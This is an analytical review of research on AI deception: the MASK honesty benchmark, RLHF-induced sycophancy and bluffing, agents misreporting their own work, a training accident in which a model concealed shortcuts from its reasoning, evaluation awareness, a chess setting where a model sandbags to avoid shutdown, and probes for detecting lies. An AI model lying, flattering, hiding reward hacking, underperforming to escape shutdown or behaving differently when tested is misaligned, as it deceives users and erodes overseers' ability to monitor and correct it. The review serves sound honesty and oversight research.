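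An early push towards answering fits Kazei's results on Qwen better than it fits a refusal that is on by default. But the experiments don't decide between the two accounts, because they used different kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or had the necessary passage removed, and left out wrong answers to answerable questions. A question about a person's birthday does have an answer, whether or not the model ever read it. A direct test of the familiarity account would train a model on text that mentions some invented people often and others rarely but omits all their birthdays, then count how often the model makes one up.

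## Does training teach models to say what they do not believe?

In tests before its release in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was faked after a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages) steered it towards the claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model identified such claims as false in its written reasoning but went along with them, partly because it judged the replies to be "low-harm".

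A statement counts as training-induced deception only if it contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true and training made it more likely. The moon-landing reply clearly meets the first condition, so a gap in the model's knowledge does not explain it. Evidence on the second condition comes from other kinds of study, and few studies test both.

### Three meanings of "deception"

Some researchers call a model deceptive when it agrees with users or bluffs because raters rewarded such replies. By this definition, a deceptive model doesn't need a purpose, and a bluffing model may have no belief about the matter. The evidence has to come from comparing the same model before and after training, which should make it give more false answers of the kind raters liked.

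Other researchers say a model is lying when it contradicts its elicited belief. To show this, they need the model to answer neutral questions consistently and to give a conflicting answer in another setting, such as a prompt that gives it a reason to lie. They don't need to know how the developer trained the model, so this evidence can't show that training is responsible.

In the strictest sense, deception means misleading someone in order to reach a goal. A contradiction isn't enough to show this, since a model that contradicts itself may be following instructions or repeating a learned pattern. Researchers also have to vary the incentive to deceive, as Shi and colleagues describe.

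These behaviours can move in opposite directions in the same model, which a single deception score would hide. Anthropic has another model probe each new Claude in about 4,100 simulated sessions and separately scores sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise), obedience to instructions to deceive a user, and unprompted deception. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models in these sessions, but it did worse than its recent predecessors on a separate test of honesty under pressure.

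### How MASK tests for a lie

That separate test is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in March 2025. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that someone should accept it as true. They built each of 1,500 examples around a claim they could check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

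The researchers first give the model a pressure prompt, in which honesty conflicts with another aim. The prompt may ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or give it facts privately and encourage it to tell the user something else. Then they ask about the same claim neutrally. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a page that ranks models on 500 unpublished examples, describes the procedure for a question such as whether San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model answers the question three times and then answers two related questions. If all the answers are consistent, they count as its belief.

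A second language model reads each reply and records which position it takes, and a program compares the positions. There are four possible outcomes:

- *Honest*: the pressured statement matches the belief.
- *Lie*: the statement differs from the belief.
- *Evasive*: the model takes no clear position under pressure.
- *No belief*: the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge.

The facts don't enter into this comparison, only into a separate accuracy score based on the neutral answers.

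The ten best-known models lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of cases. The table shows four of them and one very small model. The "neither" column and the next column are calculated from the published figures.

| | Lie | Honest | Neither | Lies as a share of clear answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 56% | 72.1% |
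| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 67% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% | 23.0% |

The headline honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so it counts evasion and ignorance as honesty. The smallest Llama gets the best score in the table largely because it seldom has a belief to contradict. Llama 3.1 405B scores almost as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but is openly honest less than half as often.

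A reader raised this problem under a forum post also titled *The MASK Benchmark* and suggested leaving out the cases that are neither honest nor lies. A MASK co-author replied that both measures are valid, but that a model that evades every question should score zero for lying. The co-author added that MASK also counts lies of omission as evasion. A model that conceals a product defect by not mentioning it therefore gets the same score as one that openly declines to comment.

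Ren and colleagues also ran most of the models ten times on each pressure prompt and counted a lie if any of the ten replies was a lie. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26.6% to 42.1%. If every reply had the same independent 26.6% chance of being a lie, the rate would have been about 95% (1 − 0.734¹⁰). The model therefore lies repeatedly on some prompts and hardly ever on others. Most of the variation is between prompts, so a large part of the error is what survey researchers call systematic.

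### Larger models knew more but were no more honest

Models trained with more computing power tended to know more but lie more. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Some of the negative correlation with honesty comes from small models that have no belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative, and in the ten-run version it disappeared. In the forum post, they say they are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

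Computing power is also a poor guide to the cause, because the models came from several companies that post-trained them differently. Ren and colleagues attribute higher honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a one-person replication, similarly notes that an estimate of training compute lumps together architecture, data, post-training and other factors. The replication added seven newer models. Most still fitted the old trend, but two, which were among the most accurate, were much more honest than the trend predicts. If some developers can make a highly capable model that rarely lies on this test, capability alone doesn't produce the lies.

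### Role-play, obedience and changed beliefs

A pressured answer can differ from a neutral one without being a lie, because the prompt may have changed what the model treats as true. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that included claims of new evidence or a well-researched case for the falsehood, and tried to ask about years covered by the models' training data. They also excluded obvious fiction and trivial requests, such as asking the model to say that the moon is made of cheese.

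Obedience to the prompt is harder to rule out. The researchers filtered out prompts that told the model to "lie" or "fabricate", but Scale Labs reports that some of the remaining prompts still directly ask the model for a position it believes is false. These make up 15 to 25% of most categories and about half of the disinformation category. Weighted by category size, they account for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the unpublished examples. A model that writes a false leaflet on request contradicts its belief without deceiving the person who asked for it, though the leaflet may deceive its readers.

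Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o whether the replies it had given under pressure were true, wording the question to take the model out of its role. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled as honest or as lies. This is good evidence that the prompts had not changed the model's belief. It is weaker evidence against the role-play objection, because a model that had only been playing a role would also say, once out of it, that its statements were false.

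The definition of a lie includes intent, but MASK doesn't measure it. Ren and colleagues say they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each reply. They did look for a motive by having models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for the honest outcomes lied less often on MASK, which they take as a sign that a model may lie when it values other goals more than honesty. However, the comparison is between different models, and training a model to be honest would probably change both its stated preferences and its behaviour, even if the preferences played no part in causing the lies.

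The lie rates are also a poor guide to how often models lie in ordinary use. Contributors wrote the prompts to make seven models lie, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and the filtering kept only prompts that drew a deceptive reply. A rate of 40% therefore means that a model lied on 40% of a set of prompts selected because they make models lie.

### Scores since 2025

In 2025 a forum post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out that xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. xAI's own safety framework set the limit at 50%. The company answered that people would use the model for programming, not as a general assistant. A year later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gave rates below 2% for its two latest models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of one of Anthropic's earlier 2026 system cards, gives honesty rates for Claude models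 that imply lie rates of 5 to 11%.

| Model | Lie rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | Original MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK, run by xAI |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | Original MASK |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.9% | MASK, run by Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | MASK, run by Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.6% | MASK, run by Anthropic |

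Grok's reported rate of lying fell from 63% to 2%, but xAI changed the grading in between. "MASK-Rectified" does not count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. That is a reasonable answer to the role-play objection, but the published figures don't show how much of the fall comes from the new rule and how much from the models. The rise from 0.67% to 1.90% between two versions of Grok is easier to interpret because xAI graded both in the same way.

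Developers also train against the behaviour that the test measures. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) states that training the model to be honest reduced deception. In this training, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), another language model rates how severe the bad behaviour in a reply is, and the training procedure lowers the reward accordingly, sometimes in settings designed to elicit that behaviour. A model trained this way may have become more honest generally, or only in situations that resemble the tests. The 1,000 public MASK examples have also been online since March 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them.

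The unpublished examples are less likely to have been in the models' training data. On those, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an honesty score of 72.3%, and the later Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning before it answered, scored 95.3%. Reasoning may account for some of the difference, since it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 82.1%. It doesn't help every model, though. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.7% with a low reasoning setting and 46.8% with a high one, a difference within the margin of error. At least for Claude, then, the improvement probably doesn't come only from exposure to the questions.

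Mythos 5.1 broke the trend, with a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the drop to system prompts that asked the model to claim, for example, that aliens built the pyramids. Whether this is a step backwards depends on whether deception requires an intent to mislead. The model contradicted its beliefs more often, and its reasoning shows that it did so knowingly, but nothing suggests that it wanted anyone to believe the false claims.

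A model may also score well because it recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that such recognition shaped a choice in 35% of the simulated sessions with Mythos 5.1 and 43% of those with its successor, Mythos 5.2. These figures come from the behavioural sessions, not from MASK, and cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changes behaviour. A model that is honest 95% of the time on a recognisable test could be less honest in ordinary use.

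### Contradictions without pressure

MASK takes the neutral answer as the model's belief. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, question that assumption and look for deception when nothing in the prompt encourages it. They use logic puzzles with made-up names. The model reads a shuffled list of who can contact whom (for example, Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres, and Brenda Torres can contact Brandon Rivera) and has to say whether the first person in the chain can reach the last. The answer is yes in half of the puzzles, where the chain is complete, and no in the rest, where one link is missing. The chains have between 3 and 80 people, and the researchers tested 16 models on 1,000 puzzles of each type and length.

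They calculate two scores. The "deceptive intention" score measures whether a model leans towards one conclusion, regardless of the facts:

*ρ* = ln(share of complete chains answered correctly / share of broken chains answered correctly)

A model that is equally accurate on both types scores zero. A positive score means that it tends to assert connections that don't exist, and a negative score means that it tends to deny ones that do. Wu and colleagues also ask each question in reverse (whether Lucy *cannot* reach the last person) and average the two results to cancel out any bias toward answering "yes".

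To calculate the "deceptive behaviour" score, *δ*, Wu and colleagues follow each question about a broken chain with an easier one about a shorter stretch that contains the same missing link. The score is the share of cases in which the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. They treat the answer to the short question as the model's belief and the answer to the long one as its statement.

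Both scores rose with the length of the chain for most models. Stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro began to contradict themselves when the chain reached about 20 people, and the weaker phi-4 did so at about five. The two scores were also correlated across models (above 0.69). Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone shows deception, because a systematic mistake can raise the first and a lack of ability can raise the second. They argue that high values of both are strong evidence of deception.

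But a model that simply can't solve the problem could also produce both. Suppose it can't follow a chain of 40 people, so it guesses, and 90% of its guesses are that a connection exists. It gets 90% of the complete chains right and 10% of the broken ones, so *ρ* is ln 9, or about 2.2. If it answers the shorter question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the long one, *δ* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Both scores are high even though the model never concealed anything it had worked out.

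One of the study's own experiments supports this reading. Wu and colleagues told two models that the user strongly suspected a path exists. The models leaned further towards inventing connections, but the behaviour score hardly changed. If that score measured a willingness to contradict a belief, a user who hopes for a particular answer should have raised it. Instead, it depended mainly on the length of the chain. The results show that a model's answers to hard and easy versions of a question can conflict in a consistent direction, which is a good reason not to trust a single neutral answer as a record of belief, but they are weak evidence that models deceive people on harmless questions.

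### Is training the cause?

MASK can't show that training teaches models to lie, because Ren and colleagues tested only models that had already been through post-training. A base model might do the same. Given the opening of a press release from a company with something to hide, it will probably write the rest in the company's voice, because that is how such texts continue. If the same model correctly answers a neutral question about the same facts, it has contradicted itself without having been rewarded for pleasing anyone. In that case, post-training would have failed to remove the behaviour rather than taught it.

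In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models for sycophancy after different amounts of training on human ratings, including none. Even before any of that training, the larger models tended to repeat opinions that a user had given in a short self-description, and the training didn't remove the tendency. People who write online often agree with whoever they are talking to, so a model can learn to agree from its training text. But most of the test questions were about opinions, so a model that agreed with the user wasn't necessarily saying something false.

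*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) is the classic demonstration that training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make things worse. The study compared models before and after this training on questions about long passages and on programming problems, and gave human evaluators a few minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models convinced the evaluators more often but were not correct more often. The evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the passage questions and 18 on the programming problems.

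Since the models started out the same, this design isolates the effect of training on approval, but it doesn't show what the models treated as true. A model that has become better at defending its answers will also defend its honest mistakes better, so a persuasive wrong answer may not contradict anything the model believes.

*Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025), covers both conditions for training-induced deception more nearly than the other studies here. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The researchers estimated a model's belief from the probability it gave to an answer, compared this with what it told the user, and calculated

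index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An honest model scores near zero on the index because its claims follow its beliefs. A model that always says the opposite of what it believes also scores near zero, since its claims still depend on its beliefs. A model scores near one only if its claims have little to do with its beliefs. Training on human feedback raised the index significantly. This is evidence that the training taught the model to bluff, saying what will please whether or not it is true, rather than to lie consistently, which would have kept the index low.

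Something similar happened in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This fits the view that ratings cause agreement, but the update included several changes at once, so the effect can't be attributed to the new reward alone. Developers now test for sycophancy directly. xAI gives Grok misleading context from a user and counts how often the model abandons a correct answer. It reports rates of 0.01% for Grok 4.5 and 0.04% for Grok 4.6.

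Training can also reduce lying. Ren and colleagues trained two older Llama 2 models to make their internal activity more like what appears when a prompt asks for honesty. Honesty scores rose by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger. Putting an instruction to be honest in the prompt instead raised them by 12.2% and 8.8%, so it worked about as well as the training. These comparisons show that developers can change how often a model lies, but they don't show where the lies came from.

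To test whether post-training caused the contradictions, researchers would have to give the same pressure prompts to a base model and to the assistant made from it. As with right and wrong answers, they should count the contradictions that training removed separately from those it added. They should compare the models only on questions where both have a consistent belief. Otherwise, post-training could raise the lie rate just by making the model's neutral answers more stable, which would give it more beliefs to contradict.

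### Lies about the model's own work

Evaluators can detect a model's false reports about its own actions without eliciting its beliefs. When a model works as an agent, writing code or operating a computer, the software logs what it does, and evaluators can compare the model's final report with the log. This is a record check rather than a reinterview.

Anthropic applies such a check to its models' training sessions with an automatic classifier. In training environments the models shared, it flagged 0.59% of sessions for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.16% to 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier flags only clear contradictions, so the true rates are probably higher. The log can't show whether the model lied or lost track of a long session. Whether a model's internal activity could distinguish the two is a question for research on lie detectors.

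The figures also compare different models. They suggest that newer models misreport their work less often, but they don't follow a single model throughout its training, which would show whether the rewards encouraged or discouraged false reports.

### When a penalty teaches silence

Much of the evidence that a model knows it is saying something false comes from its written reasoning, as in the moon-landing case. Training can make a model less candid in that reasoning, which makes the evidence less reliable.

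In October 2026 Google described an accident of this kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts in its tasks had been applied by mistake to the text of its reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

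Because the penalty applied to the text, the model could avoid it either by not taking a shortcut or by not writing about one, and at least some of the change came from the model taking shortcuts without mentioning them. This comes closer than MASK to showing that training caused a model to mislead, since a particular change in behaviour followed a particular reward. However, the model only left something out of its reasoning, which would not be a lie under MASK, which tests for explicit false statements. The incident also doesn't show that the model planned to hide anything, since reasoning that didn't mention the shortcut simply earned more reward.

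The accident also makes the falling lie rates of 2026 harder to interpret. If a developer lowers the reward for deceptive replies, and the model that judges the replies also reads the reasoning, training may remove the admission of a lie from the reasoning, with or without removing the lie itself. A later evaluator would then find fewer cases in which the model writes in its reasoning that a claim is false, either because the model had become more honest or because it had stopped writing down what it recognised.

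## Can a model's internal state show whether it is mistaken or lying?

Even if a model stops writing down which of its claims are false, it still has to compute its answer, and researchers with access to its internal numbers can record that computation. As the model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. A probe is a small program that uses a hidden state to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true.

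To build a linear probe, the simplest kind, researchers give the model statements they have already labelled, such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Spain" (false). They record the hidden state at the end of each statement and calculate

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

where *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the numbers in the hidden state. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that true statements tend to score above zero and false ones below. The model itself doesn't change. The researchers then apply the same weights to statements they held back.

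Suppose two models both tell a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. One is mistaken, and the other is lying, since it answers Canberra whenever someone asks neutrally. Researchers hope that the sentence produces a hidden state like that of a true statement in the mistaken model and like that of a false statement in the lying one, so that a probe would give them opposite scores. A model that made up its answer might score somewhere in between.

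### What a probe would have to show

The labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it, and the two differ exactly when the model is mistaken. A probe that gives low scores to all false statements, including mistakes, would detect errors well but couldn't tell a mistake from a lie. To do that, its score has to follow the model's elicited belief even when the belief is wrong.

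In a direct test, researchers would fit the probe only to statements on which the model's neutral answers are consistent and correct. They would then apply it to the model's consistent mistakes, which should score as true, and to its lies, which should score as false. Some of the lies should come from prompts that don't mention lying, because otherwise the probe may only be detecting the instruction to lie.

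The probe should also provide information that the output doesn't, and the output includes the model's answer probabilities as well as its words. Anyone who can see those probabilities can use them without a probe.

Most studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement and a randomly chosen false one in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

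### Do hidden states hold more than the output?

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a question by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one. The model's knowledge, according to a given scoring method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states does clearly better than every score based on its output probabilities.

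One study sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A linear probe measured more knowledge than the best output score in all three models. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

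*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave models the premises of a logical argument with a conclusion that either followed or had one detail changed, and asked for a YES or a NO. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES all 1,200 times. A linear probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the model's score for YES minus its score for NO also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. This difference was above zero for every conclusion, which is why the model always said YES, but it tended to be higher for valid ones. Raising the cut-off for a YES increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was less than 0.01 higher than the output's.

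The gap that Gekhman and colleagues found probably comes partly from the type of task. In the logic problems, everything the model needs is in the prompt, whereas the factual questions require it to recall something, which models often fail to do. The comparison also favoured the probe, which was trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four types, while the output scores had no training. A probe can learn from such questions what correct answers to them tend to look like. Model size doesn't explain the gap, and a general lean towards YES can't, because the study compared answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change their ranking.

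Villuri and colleagues encountered this problem when they had models write their own conclusions. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the hidden states.

The choice of output score matters just as much. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and wrong answers on fifty questions from a multiple-choice science test. On new questions, they picked the option whose hidden state lay furthest in that direction. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48% to 80%. But the 48% comes from scoring each option separately by the average log-probability of its tokens, so the options never appear together in the prompt. A stronger comparison would list all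 four options and use the probabilities of the letters A to D.

That would probably close much of the gap, judging by results from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They trained a probe to predict which of two answers a model's letter probabilities favored, without telling the probe which answer was right. On the same science test, with a closely related Qwen model, the probe chose the correct answer 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the average log-probability. The letter probabilities therefore seem to contain much of the information that the average log-probability lacks.

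Two other studies found small gains from using hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to a combination of several output measures, and Kazei compared them with simple features of the prompt. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) gives more support for hidden knowledge. A linear model fitted to hidden states from a few dozen examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answer did, especially less common statistics. However, a written answer is the weakest comparison in the table.

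| | Task | What the hidden states had to beat | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Recalling facts | Best of several output probabilities | 40% more knowledge on average |
| Villuri and colleagues | Checking logical conclusions | Score for YES minus score for NO | 0.076 AUROC in the smallest model, 0.008 in the largest |
| *Detecting Errors* | Identifiers that may not exist | Combined output measures | 0.002 to 0.004 AUROC |
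| *Detecting Errors* | Multiple-choice questions | Combined output measures | 0.03 to 0.06 AUROC |
| Kazei | Factual questions | Features of the prompt | About 3 percentage points or less |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Multiple-choice science | Average log-probability of each option | 10 to 32 percentage points |
| *Revealing economic facts* | Estimating statistics | Written answer | Often more accurate |

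Most of what probes find seems to be available from the output, if researchers read it well. The best evidence for hidden knowledge comes from the recall of facts that models have trouble producing.

Hidden knowledge would also make lies harder to identify. When a model gives a wrong answer 1,000 times while its hidden state favours the right one, the probe result resembles that of a lie. But nobody gave the model a reason to deceive, so recall failure is the more likely explanation. The same kind of conflict can appear in the output alone. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports a test in which a Llama model received false statements about an invented world and repeated a falsehood about a city 17 times. In ten of those cases, the model assigned a higher probability to the true answer.

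### Probes for factual correctness

Probes often fail on questions unlike those in their training set. If correct answers in the training set tend to be short, a probe can do well by detecting short answers, and it will then fail wherever length and correctness are unrelated.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Correct answers were followed by each word equally often, and so were wrong answers. As a result, neither length nor the added word alone predicts whether the word is right.

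They trained the probes on trivia questions from TriviaQA, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and then applied them unchanged to two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. These probes beat conventional ones in five of six comparisons on the new sets. On TriviaQA, the conventional probes did better for two of the three models, as we would expect if they had learned shortcuts that work only on that set.

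These results come from non-linear probes, small neural networks that could bring the shortcut back by giving a high score when a short answer precedes "True" or a long one precedes "False". Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The study's linear probes are better evidence because they can't combine answer length with the word "True" or "False" in this way unless the model has already done so. The strongest type of linear probe scored 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA, so a weak signal does carry over.

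The direction also seems to depend on the type of question. Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for science questions and for TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions were nearly at right angles in most of their models. In three smaller models, the science direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points, while a direction fitted to TruthfulQA raised it by 38 to 45 points. The findings of both studies can be correct, since TriviaQA, HaluEval and PopQA all ask for ordinary facts.

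An AUROC of 0.7 means that hidden states partly distinguish wrong answers from right ones even when the model has no incentive to deceive. As such probes improve, ordinary mistakes will look more like lies, which will make the two harder to separate.

### Lies told on instruction

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of answer from the open model Llama 3.1 8B: correct answers, wrong answers to plain questions (which they call hallucinations), and wrong answers it gave when told to lie. They plotted the model's hidden states along the two directions of greatest variation. The three kinds of answer formed distinct but partly overlapping groups, and the hallucinations lay closer to the correct answers than the lies did.

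This is roughly the pattern one would hope for, but every lie followed a prompt that asked for a falsehood and no hallucination did, so the difference between the groups may come from the instruction. Huan and colleagues also didn't measure how often a detector based on these directions would classify an answer correctly.

They tested whether the model's internal activity affects what it says. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) reduced lying on instruction to about the rate of ordinary wrong answers. When the model was told to lie, shifting its hidden states in the direction of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%. These parts of the model therefore help produce lies, though they may do so by carrying the instruction rather than a record of what is true.

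The same paper cites a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose linear probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even such a detector would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. In 100,000 replies containing 100 lies, it would catch at least 95 of the lies but also flag about 1,000 honest replies.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) comes closer to separating concealment from ignorance. It adapts a technique in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto gives a model a question with several candidate answers and uses the model's internal states to find which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, this method identified the right answer with 70 to 87% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. On questions the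 models couldn't answer, its accuracy was 28 to 40%.

When a model hid an answer it knew, recognition stayed high. When researchers used unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove a fact, recognition fell to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer. This is good evidence that a probe can distinguish a model that won't give an answer from one that doesn't know it. A mistaken model differs from both because it has a definite belief in the wrong answer. To cover that case, the method would have to pick Sydney for a model that always answers Sydney.

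### Asking the model whether it lied

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to detect lies told by models of the same kind. Each detector receives a conversation followed by a question such as "Did you lie?" and answers A for yes or B for no. It does not read hidden states.

The dataset contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, some taken from MASK. In one setting, a model playing chess is told in its instructions that it will be shut down and deleted if its rating gets too high. It picks a worse move and then defends it. In another, a few worked examples mark the correct answer with a star. When the star later appears on a wrong answer, the model chooses that answer and justifies it with arguments about the subject, without mentioning the star.

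The original labels were based on signs such as a model changing its answer under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with access to the correct answers and changed about 25% of the labels. The largest differences were in the sycophancy settings, where a model may change its answer by chance and happen to agree with the user. GPT-5's judgements are also uncertain, since it agreed with a human annotator on 60 to 100% of examples, depending on the category, in samples of ten or fewer.

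Hopkins and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 models on about 5,000 examples covering half of the lie types. The AUROC on those types rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. More varied training data didn't help. Whether the training carried over to another setting depended on surface similarity. For example, training on one setting where models deny an ability helped with the chess setting, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

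A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without such training. Part of the task may be easy, because some settings openly instruct the model to lie, and a detector that reads the whole conversation can use that instruction. Models also did better when asked about another AI's conduct than about their own.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure on new types of lie:

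- *No access to the cause.* The part of the model that explains an answer may have no information about what produced it. A model that followed the star may then give a plausible reason without concealing anything, and training can't teach it to report a cause it has no access to.
- *Reflexes labelled as lies.* A stick insect misleads birds without planning to. A model with little confidence in its answer may likewise agree with a user just because of how the user put the question, in which case the detector learns to recognise agreement.
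- *Beliefs that change with the context.* This is the role-play problem that MASK also faces. If a model playing a company spokesperson treats different things as true, the detector learns to spot a change of role instead of a lie.

The first explanation fits the better results on questions about another AI, but so does the simpler idea that a model asked about itself stays in character. If the other two explanations are right, some of the statements labeled as lies aren't lies, so even a perfect lie detector would do badly on this test.

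Probes could avoid the first problem, since a hidden state may contain a trace of the star even if the model can't report it. They don't avoid the other two, because researchers need the same labels to train a probe on lies. Hopkins and colleagues did not test probes but expect them to have their own generalisation problems.

### Truth, or something that goes with it?

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, makes the best-known objection to these methods. Part of its objection is empirical, since two prominent probing methods failed when the test statements differed from the training statements in simple ways, such as containing the word "not". Later work has partly answered this. According to the overview by Huan and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues found one direction that separates true from false statements with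 or without a negation, and a second that depends on the negation and explains the earlier failures.

The other part of the objection is conceptual and applies even to a probe that makes no mistakes in testing. Suppose every true statement in the data is widely repeated and every false one is rare. A probe that tracks how often people repeat a claim would then score perfectly, but it would classify a popular myth as true. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because sorting the statements by truth or by how often they are repeated would give the same result.

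Yu and colleagues have shown that a probe trained to pick out correct answers can instead pick up on how probable the model finds each answer. They trained probes on two sets of accurately labelled answers. In one set, the model always gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and in the other, always a lower probability. On new questions, probes trained on the first set did better than the average log-probability, and probes trained on the second did worse, in all twelve combinations of model and test. The second kind had apparently learned to pick answers to which the model gave a low probability. Even a probe trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to rank the more probable one higher, chose the correct answer 78% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

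These results don't rule out a separate signal for truth, but if one exists, it was too weak to outweigh the model's preferences. An intervention by Yu and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. They pushed a model's hidden states in a direction meant to favour correct answers, but this favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, right or wrong.

One reply is to design experiments in which the rival properties no longer vary together. Bhandari and colleagues do this for features like length by using balanced labels. Dingeto's unlearning test does it for every property of the text alone, since the questions and candidate answers can stay the same while the model's knowledge changes. Each such experiment excludes some rival properties, though none can exclude them all.

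A better reply, at least for detecting lies, is that the probe only needs to track what the model treats as true, even if it is false. The answer to which a model assigns the highest probability when asked neutrally is close to what "elicited belief" means. On this view, the finding of Yu and colleagues is a problem for detecting errors but may help with detecting lies, because a mistaken model's false answer would get a high score.

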